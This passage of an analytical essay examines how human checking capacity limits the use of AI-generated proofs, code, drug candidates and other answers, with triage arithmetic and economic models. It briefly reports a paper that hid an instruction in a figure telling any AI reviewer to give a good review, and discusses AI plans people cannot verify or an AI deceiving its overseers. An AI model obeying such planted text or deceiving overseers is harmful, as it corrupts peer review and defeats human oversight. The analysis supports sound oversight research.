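This divided the work efficiently, since a computer checked the steps and people checked the meaning, but OpenAI chose those people. The committee published the code so that others could repeat the comparison, although the written proof remained private.

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had objected to this kind of trust in 1979. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, simplify it, teach it and use it, and find mistakes along the way. They cited an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year and remarked that most were ignored. They expected formal proofs about programs to get even less attention, because these proofs were too long and dull for anyone to want to read.

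The usual reply is that a machine can check a proof however dull it is. Lean has made that reply much stronger than it was in 1979, and the Yang–Mills committee relied on Lean. But the objection still applies to everything the machine does not do. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that a formalisation does not establish whether a result is new or important. Hansen's team found the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof by comparing two texts.

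Close reading can also turn up valuable results. In December, outside researchers noticed that a paper produced with OpenAI's model contained the solution to a harder problem than the one it was written to solve, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*. The harder problem concerns the minimum size of circuits needed for certain computations. Discoveries like this may go unnoticed for years if nobody reads a correct paper closely.

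### Code that arrives faster than reviewers can read it

Programmers usually have a colleague read a change before they add it to a product. This review is a light check, but the effort of reviewing a line of code has not fallen nearly as fast as the effort of writing one. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, developers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release as before.

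Slow review is one possible reason. Developers may also be writing less valuable code, or putting more changes into each release. Figures from Faros AI suggest that review is a factor. In 2025 the company compared teams among more than 10,000 developers and found that those using AI heavily merged 98 per cent more changes, while review time rose by 91 per cent. But those teams may have differed in other ways, and Faros AI has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells tools for measuring engineering work.

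*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that had not. The amount of new code jumped in the first month and returned to normal after about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30 per cent and the complexity of the code by about 40 per cent. Both stayed up, so later changes to the code took more work. Most of these faults are reversible, since a programmer can rewrite a badly organised function, but rewriting it gets harder as other code comes to depend on it.

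Some faults in code do permanent harm at once. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and its founder announced that he had written none of the code himself. Within days, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. The fault exposed about 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook fixed it within hours of the warning, and users could replace their keys, but they could not make private again any email addresses or messages that strangers had already read.

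An ordinary security review would very probably have caught the fault, a well-known mistake in setting up a database. But someone who decided how closely to check code by how new or complicated it was might still have checked this code only lightly, even though the data people would put into the database made the stakes high.

### A handful of molecules from 36 million

Laboratory science has a natural barrier that software lacks, because somebody has to make a molecule before it can do anything. In August 2025, Aarti Krishnan, James Collins and colleagues at MIT reported in *Cell* that they had used AI to design more than 36 million possible antibiotics. They made and tested 24, and seven killed bacteria selectively.

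In one part of the project, the researchers looked for a drug for gonorrhoea. They started from a promising chemical fragment and had AI programs generate about 7 million molecules containing it. They then used software to remove those with low predicted activity, probable toxicity to human cells or a close resemblance to existing antibiotics. About 1,000 remained. The researchers asked chemical suppliers about 80 of them, but the suppliers could make only two. One killed the bacterium in a dish and worked in mice.

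In the other part, the programs had more freedom and generated about 29 million molecules against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections. Filtering reduced these to about 90, of which the team managed to obtain 22. Six of the 22 worked well against drug-resistant strains in a dish.

The backlog did no direct harm, but it left useful drugs undiscovered. In the search for the gonorrhoea drug, the last and most selective step also had little to do with how promising a molecule was. The team could obtain only two molecules, and the 78 it could not obtain might have included better antibiotics.

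If a laboratory automates the testing as well, the shortage moves to interpreting the results. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported making 41 new materials, out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. Software identified each product from its X-ray pattern. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded in 2024 that none of the materials was new. In many cases, they argued, the robot had made a known compound whose atoms were mixed more randomly than those in the material the software identified. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better than the software had.

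That error was reversible because the laboratory had published its data and outsiders had time to study them. The robots had worked for 17 days. The dispute, which lasted months, would have been much harder to resolve if the laboratory had kept only the software's conclusions.

### Limits on what people may submit

Institutions that accept work from anyone have started to limit submissions. In October 2025, arXiv, the site where many scientists post papers before journals review them, announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv explained that AI had made such papers quick to write and that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references. Its moderators are volunteers, and the rule passes the checking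 to journals and conferences.

In a July 2025 notice, the US National Institutes of Health instead capped each lead researcher at six funding applications a year, starting that September. At least one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency also refused to consider applications that AI had substantially written.

For years, the curl project paid people who reported security faults in its widely used program for transferring data. It stopped at the end of January 2026. Fewer than 5 per cent of the reports in 2025 were genuine, down from more than 15 per cent before, and Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, blamed much of the decline on AI-generated reports. If three volunteers each spend an hour on every report and one report in 20 is genuine, they spend 60 hours in total for each real fault they find.

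These measures are simple to enforce because they depend on a document's type, its sender or the reward, so nobody has to judge its contents. For the same reason, they don't vary with the stakes. Under a cap of six, a seventh application is treated the same whether it concerns a dangerous pathogen or a harmless one. Ending the payments discourages careless reports, but it may also discourage someone who would have found a serious fault.

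Mathematicians who use Lean have set up two tiers of checking. In the main library, mathlib, people review every contribution to a high standard. Lean Pool, a newer collection, accepts work outside mathlib's scope and replaces human review with automatic style checks and language-model review. It still rejects proofs with gaps. Its description on Reservoir, a directory of Lean projects, lists 129 projects and about 900,000 lines. This works because Lean checks the logic in both tiers. Human reviewers also judge whether the definitions are right and whether others can easily build on the work.

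A language model reviewer is easier to get past when authors know about it. Retraction Watch describes a paper with an instruction telling any AI reviewer to give a good review, hidden in a figure in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The publisher retracted the paper after Nick Brown, who investigates errors in research, found the same instruction in a preprint.

Another option is to ask fewer questions whose answers are hard to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs a collection of unsolved mathematical problems for testing AI systems. It explains in *FrontierMath* that it picks problems for which a program can test a proposed solution, because judging written papers takes a lot of work and even people make mistakes at it. This is close to the advice Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave in 2012. However, choosing problems this way leaves out many of the questions mathematicians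 care about most.

### When other work depends on an unchecked answer

The backlogs of unchecked answers include low-stakes ones as well as dangerous ones, and most of the errors found in them so far could be corrected. OpenAI attached a notice to each withdrawn manuscript, and chemists can ignore a molecule that fails. Errors are harder to correct once other people have built on the answer.

The sign error in the October release was in one manuscript, but OpenAI had to withdraw three because two others used the faulty construction. Another paper in the release claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the release, neither of which has been confirmed. If this paper and the two it depends on each have an independent 10 per cent chance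 of a fatal error, the chance that all three are sound is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. For a chain of ten such papers, it would be about 35 per cent.

Mathematicians can at least trace a result back to the work it relies on, because papers list what they cite. But citations are becoming less reliable. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to work that does not exist. Retraction Watch reports that they found such references in about one paper in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. A false reference is easy to delete, but someone may already have based a treatment guideline or an experiment on the claim it appeared to support.

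Software developers often can't see the chain. In 2013, programmers added a feature to Log4j, a free component that records what a program is doing. The feature let attackers take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. By the time anyone reported the danger, in late 2021, developers had built Log4j into a vast number of products, often inside other components. People, not AI, had written the faulty code, and Log4j's developers released a fix within weeks. But a US government review board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

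An answer that nobody uses can wait without doing much harm, so the best time for a deeper check is just before something else depends on it. In the October release, the two results behind the paper on equations would then move ahead of more famous results that support nothing yet. To tell which unchecked parts of their code had become important, developers would have to record each use of a component, including the copies inside other components.

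## Does scarce checking capacity hold back only the dangerous answers?

OpenAI's manuscripts caused a backlog of mostly low-stakes answers. With triage, a shortage of experts is supposed to delay only the few answers that need a full check instead. Whether it does depends on how many answers arrive, how many need a full check and how long each check takes.

### The monthly load

Suppose an oracle gives *V* answers a month, and a share *s* of them belongs in the top tier. Sorting an answer takes *t* hours, a light check *a* hours and a full check *b* hours. The monthly load in expert hours is

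*V*[*t* + (1 − *s*)*a* + *sb*].

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 answers to check each month and puts 1 per cent of them in the top tier. As an illustration, sorting takes 0.1 hours per answer, a full check of a top-tier answer takes 500 hours, and a light check of any other answer takes 0.5 hours. The full check is shorter than the microbe's 2,000 hours because the top tier also includes easier cases. Each month, sorting then takes 1,000 hours, light checks 4,950 and full checks 50,000, for a total of 55,950. The hundred top-tier answers account for 89 per cent of the work. Fully checking all 10,000 answers would take 5 million hours. With 60,000 expert hours a month, or roughly 400 full-time experts, the organisation could complete the tiered checks but come nowhere near fully checking every answer.

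At ten times the volume, sorting and light checks alone take 59,500 hours. That leaves the experts 500 hours, enough to fully check only one of the 1,000 answers that need it.

With a capacity of 60,000 hours, the experts can keep up with everything until the oracle gives about 10,700 answers a month. Between there and about 100,800 answers, they can still sort every answer and do all the light checks, so only top-tier answers wait. Scarce capacity therefore holds back only the dangerous answers over a roughly ninefold range of volume. Above that range, brackets wait too.

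Even within that range, each extra bracket leaves less time for checking drugs and microbes. At 20,000 answers a month, the experts can finish 96 of the 200 full checks needed, and at 50,000, only 60 of 500. At 20,000 answers a month, the backlog grows by about 104 a month, so after a year about 1,250 answers are waiting and a new one has to wait 13 months.

All this assumes that the experts do the light checks first. If they started with the top tier, then at 20,000 answers a month the 200 full checks would need 100,000 hours, and nobody would check any brackets. An organisation can avoid both extremes by reserving some hours for each tier, but then both tiers may have a queue.

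The limits also depend on the size of the top tier:

| Share in the top tier | Monthly answers above which full checks fall behind | Monthly answers above which light checks fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54,600 | 100,100 |
| 1% | 10,700 | 100,800 |
| 10% | 1,190 | 109,100 |
| 25% | 480 | 126,300 |

The right-hand limit hardly changes, because it depends almost entirely on the time for sorting and light checks. The left-hand limit falls by a factor of more than 100. If the oracle produced 10,000 answers a month and 25 per cent were top-tier, about the share found for safety-related nuclear equipment, the experts could fully check 110 of those 2,500 answers. Only top-tier answers would be left waiting, but they would make up nearly a quarter of the oracle's output.

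Six minutes is also optimistic for sorting, since the sorter has to find out how people will use the answer and think of the worst harm it could cause. If sorting took an hour, light checks would fall behind once there were more than about 40,100 answers a month. AI checkers could speed up both sorting and checking, though they may make the same errors as the oracle.

### When the number of answers keeps growing

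*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) studies this problem in patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which have to review whatever people submit. It defines the load as the number of submissions multiplied by the hours each one takes to review. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, the load eventually overtakes capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start.

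Suppose capacity stays fixed and the load grows at a yearly rate *g*. A measure that permanently cuts the load to a fraction *f* of what it would have been postpones the overload by

ln(1/*f*) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

If the checking load grows 30 per cent a year, growth cancels out a permanent 95 per cent cut in 11.4 years and a doubling of staff in 2.6. If the load grows tenfold every year, the cut is cancelled out in about 1.3 years and the doubling of staff in less than four months. In the worked example, triage divides the load by 89. Growth would cancel out that reduction in about 17 years at 30 per cent a year, or just under 2 years at tenfold a year.

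Slowing the growth of the load has a more lasting effect. Reducing it from 30 to 15 per cent a year nearly doubles the time left before the overload. Hiring prevents the overload only if the workforce grows by at least the same percentage as the load. At 30 per cent growth, an office that starts with twice the capacity it needs and never hires would be overloaded after 2.6 years. If it added a tenth of its original staff every year, it would be overloaded after about 3.9 years.

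Naito describes his basic constraint, that the load must stay within capacity, as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the 30 per cent is only an example. He reports that scientists who adopted language models produced 23.7 to 89.3 per cent more preprints, depending on their field and background, but this was a one-off jump. He considers growth of 10 to 27 per cent a year plausible if adoption spread over a few years. He also reports that Japan's patent office received about 2.7 times as many applications in December 2025 as in November. Tenfold growth every year is far more than any of these figures supports.

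The analysis also applies only where anybody can submit work. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a hospital's own doctors because the hospital controls how many cases they see. A company that owns an oracle can similarly stop asking questions when its experts are busy. A public service with millions of users would find it much harder to limit questions.

His own proposal is to cap the hours reviewers spend, limit how much each verified person can submit, and make long or complicated submissions harder to send. Software would count things such as pages and references, so reviewers would not have to judge the contents. Length would be a poor guide to stakes, but limits on the number of questions would still reduce the load. In simulations with assumed parameters, the full scheme postponed the overload by a median of three years compared with only adding capacity. In the median case, half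 of the submissions still exceeded capacity by the tenth year, compared with 82 per cent without the scheme.

### Waiting that more staff cannot shorten

The load formula counts only expert hours, which an organisation can buy, but some checks also need calendar time. In the standard test of whether a drug causes cancer, for example, laboratories give it to rats for about two years.

If an organisation has too few expert hours, the queue grows and each new answer waits longer than the last. A two-year test, by contrast, delays every answer by the same two years, because laboratories can run many tests at once. With 100 such answers arriving each month, about 2,400 would be under test at any time, and 100 would finish every month. The delay doesn't limit how many answers people can eventually use, as long as they can pay for enough animals and laboratory space.

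A fixed delay can still be a serious obstacle if the oracle improves quickly. Suppose it proposes a better version of the drug every year, and each time the developer abandons the current two-year test to start a new one. The developer will never finish a test. To finish one, they have to stay with an older design even though the oracle has already proposed one that looks better.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of a check as the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the truth becomes apparent, divided by the expert's experience. That time may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment in a new company. They count the whole wait, even if the expert spends only an afternoon on the check, because whoever approves the answer remains responsible until its effects are known.

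The formula divides by experience on the idea that experts can predict an outcome without waiting for it. But more experienced experts also charge more. If an expert with twice the experience charges three times as much, the check costs 50% more. The formula probably overstates the cost of a rat study, because the toxicologist can work on other things while the animals age. It may understate the cost of checking a microbe unlike any released before, because nobody has the experience that would shorten the wait.

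### What happens to the answers nobody has time to check

Catalini and colleagues expect many AI answers to be used without the check that this section has so far assumed. They argue that as computing makes AI work cheaper, people's capacity to verify that work becomes the main limit on useful economic growth. In their model, firms hand a task to AI when this is cheaper than paying a person, and they verify the result only when the check fits within a budget. With enough computing power, AI can do almost every task affordably, but human experience still limits the share that people can afford to verify. That share may shrink if junior staff no longer learn by doing routine work.

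Firms in the model use the unverified work anyway. They skip the checks that are most expensive and involve the longest waits, so the drug and the microbe go unchecked rather than the bracket. A shortage of experts would then slow nothing down, and the most dangerous answers would get the least checking, which is the opposite of what triage is meant to achieve.

A firm has a reason to do this if it keeps the profit while other people bear most of the harm, like the microbe company that could lose no more than its own assets. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking produces tools and knowledge about what goes wrong, which help others, and the firm earns nothing from helping them.

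In the paper's outline of this argument, each firm adds checking until another unit would cost as much as the harm it would spare the firm itself. Suppose that *v* units of checking cost *v*²/2, and that each unit prevents harm worth 10. After *v* units, the next one costs about *v*, so 10 units is best for society. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm will do 1 unit, and a firm that bears none will do no checking. The paper recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms pay for more of the harm they cause.

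These results are theoretical, and the paper leaves the full mathematics of this part to a later version. They also depend on the assumption that checking can't become cheaper nearly as fast as production. But there is some evidence that overworked reviewers approve more. Naito cites a study of patent examiners who had less time for each application after a promotion. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

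Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites it as one case in which chemists could make a drug before biologists could verify its long-term effects. But the defects were visible at birth, within months of the mothers taking the drug, so the larger failure was that nobody had properly tested it for use in pregnancy.

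The drug's history in the United States shows that a shortage of checking holds something back only when approval is required first. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept objecting until news of the birth defects arrived in late 1961. If she had been too busy to object, the drug would have gone on sale. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's approval for a new drug. After that, a delay at the agency kept drugs off the market. An organisation with an oracle needs the same rule for its top tier, so that nobody acts on an answer before the experts have approved it.

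### More answers or better ones

If an organisation holds every top-tier answer until it has been checked, a faster oracle hardly helps. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and retrain on the ones that pass. With a fixed budget, the number of candidates a system can handle is the budget divided by the combined cost of generating and checking one. When checking costs much more than generating (the "verification-dominated regime"), the cost of generating barely affects that number.

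Suppose experts have 60,000 hours to replicate the oracle's drug candidates at 40 hours each, and generating each candidate takes the equivalent of 0.01 hours. They can handle about 1,500 candidates. If 5 per cent of these are new drugs that work, and the check detects 80 per cent of those, the experts will find 60 drugs. Cutting the generation time to zero would add less than one candidate. Halving the time for a check would double the number of drugs found, and so would doubling the share of candidates that are new drugs that work to 10 per cent. A better oracle is therefore still valuable when checks are scarce, provided that its answers are right more often.

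*NOVA* also describes a "contamination trap", in which a check that once worked well starts to let through mostly errors. Suppose a light check passes 90 per cent of good candidates and 1 per cent of bad ones. At first, 30 per cent of candidates are good and new, 50 per cent are bad, and the rest repeat earlier discoveries. Fewer than 2 per cent of the new candidates that pass are bad. Once the easy discoveries run out, only 0.1 per cent of candidates are good and new, while 50 per cent are still bad. About 85 per cent of the new candidates that pass are then bad. To bring this down to 10 per cent, the check would have to pass no more than 0.02 per cent of bad candidates, one-fiftieth of the original rate.

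Testing the light check on the oracle's early discoveries would give no warning of this, because the check itself would be as good as before. The remedy is to test the light tier again as the oracle moves on to harder problems. The trap matters less for brackets, because a factory's hundredth ordinary bracket is as useful as its first, so good answers don't run out.

### Are the dangerous answers the valuable ones?

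Holding back 1 per cent of answers would lose little value if they were worth about as much as the others, but a lot if they included the cures and inventions that people built the oracle to find.

Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He argues that people can't check the most important answers at all. He is concerned with a "pivotal act", an action large enough to prevent anyone from later building an AI that destroys humanity. If people could work out such an action themselves, they wouldn't need the AI. The AI's plan must therefore depend on knowledge they lack, so they can't work out everything the plan would do themselves.

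His two further reasons are that a powerful AI considers options people would never think of, and that its plan takes effect through a long chain of events in a world nobody fully understands. He concludes that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. He compares the problem to showing somebody in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not know why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they have never heard of.

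But if they had a working air conditioner, they could feel the cold air without understanding the physics. Doctors likewise prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that patients recover. Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing when people can't try the plan on a small scale first, or when the AI is trying to deceive them. He expects both problems with a pivotal act. People can test an ordinary drug candidate in a small trial, which limits the damage if the AI is deceiving them.

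Christiano replied in 2022 that Yudkowsky's claim doesn't fit experience in research and development, where in almost every field checking a result is much easier than producing it. A chemist can measure in a few days whether a molecule blocks an enzyme, but finding one that does can take years.

Both men could be partly right, because Christiano compares the work of checking an answer with the work people would need to find it themselves. If people need 100,000 hours to discover a drug and 2,000 to check it, checking takes a fiftieth of the time. But an oracle that proposes one such drug every hour would create 2,000 hours of checking each hour.

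Christiano described a harder case in a 2018 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

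The choice may be easier for an accelerator than it looks. If the design were wrong, the most likely result would be an expensive machine that didn't work. Engineers could work in stages, building one magnet, measuring its field and continuing only if it matched the prediction, so they wouldn't have to rely on understanding the argument. People have to give up an answer entirely only when they can neither check it nor try it safely. The mirror bacterium is one example, and a pivotal act of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind is probably another. Nobody has counted how many other valuable answers would be in the same position.

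### How much could modest answers deliver?

There is no direct evidence on how value would be distributed across an oracle's answers, but there is some for inventions. Scherer and Harhoff examined eight data sets in 2000 and found that the most valuable 10 per cent of inventions and innovations earned between 48 and 93 per cent of total returns. If returns follow a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for such lopsided data, the top 1 per cent's share is the square of the top 10 per cent's share, so it would be between 23 and 86 per cent.

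Suppose the value of an oracle's answers is equally lopsided and 1 per cent of them are in the top tier. If danger is unrelated to value, people who never use a top-tier answer will lose about 1 per cent of the benefit on average. If the most dangerous answers are also the most valuable, they will lose between 23 and 86 per cent. That range is based on what inventors and companies earned, which may differ greatly from the benefit to everyone else.

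Value and danger are likely to be somewhat connected. When more people use a drug, it can do more good, but a hidden fault in it can also do more harm. A microbe is attractive for cleaning up soil because it spreads by itself, which also makes it dangerous.

Some very valuable answers are still easy to check. Oral rehydration solution, a mixture of sugar, salts and water for people with severe diarrhoea, has saved tens of millions of lives by common estimates. Doctors could try it on a few patients, see within hours whether they were improving and switch to a drip if they weren't. Worldwide use made the stakes enormous, but by then doctors had plenty of evidence from small trials.

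People also don't have to give up the whole top tier. At 50,000 answers a month, the experts in the first example could fully check 60 of the 500 top-tier answers. Suppose they could pick the 60 most valuable. These would provide about half of the tier's value if it were distributed as in the least lopsided of the inventions data, and more than 90 per cent if it were as concentrated as in the most lopsided. But it is hard to know which answers are most valuable before testing them.

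A safer substitute can also be better than the dangerous answer, even if it does less. With the earlier figures, the microbe has a benefit of 50,000 expert hours. Subtracting 42,000 for a full check and the remaining risk leaves a net benefit of 8,000. Suppose the oracle could instead design an enzyme that breaks down the solvent but can't reproduce. If a faulty enzyme could do no more damage than the faulty drug, replication would be the best check, and only 440 hours would need to be subtracted for the check and the remaining risk. The enzyme would then be the better choice if its benefit was more than 8,440 hours, about 17 per cent of the microbe's. An organisation short of experts could therefore ask the oracle for a less dangerous alternative before starting a full check.

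Nobody knows how often such an alternative exists. A factory with a small patch of polluted soil could spray it with the enzyme every month, but spraying a whole river basin that often might be far too expensive. For some problems, the benefit may come only from something that spreads or from an action that affects everyone at once.

Competition also makes holding back harder. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano argued that people can't take AI slowly because others aren't taking it slowly. Even without rivals, he expected most people to want the benefits soon, and he guessed that the problem would still be perhaps a third as large. If one company keeps its microbe in the laboratory for two years of tests, a competitor may sell a similar one after a light check. The first company would lose the market, and the river would be no better protected than if neither company had waited.
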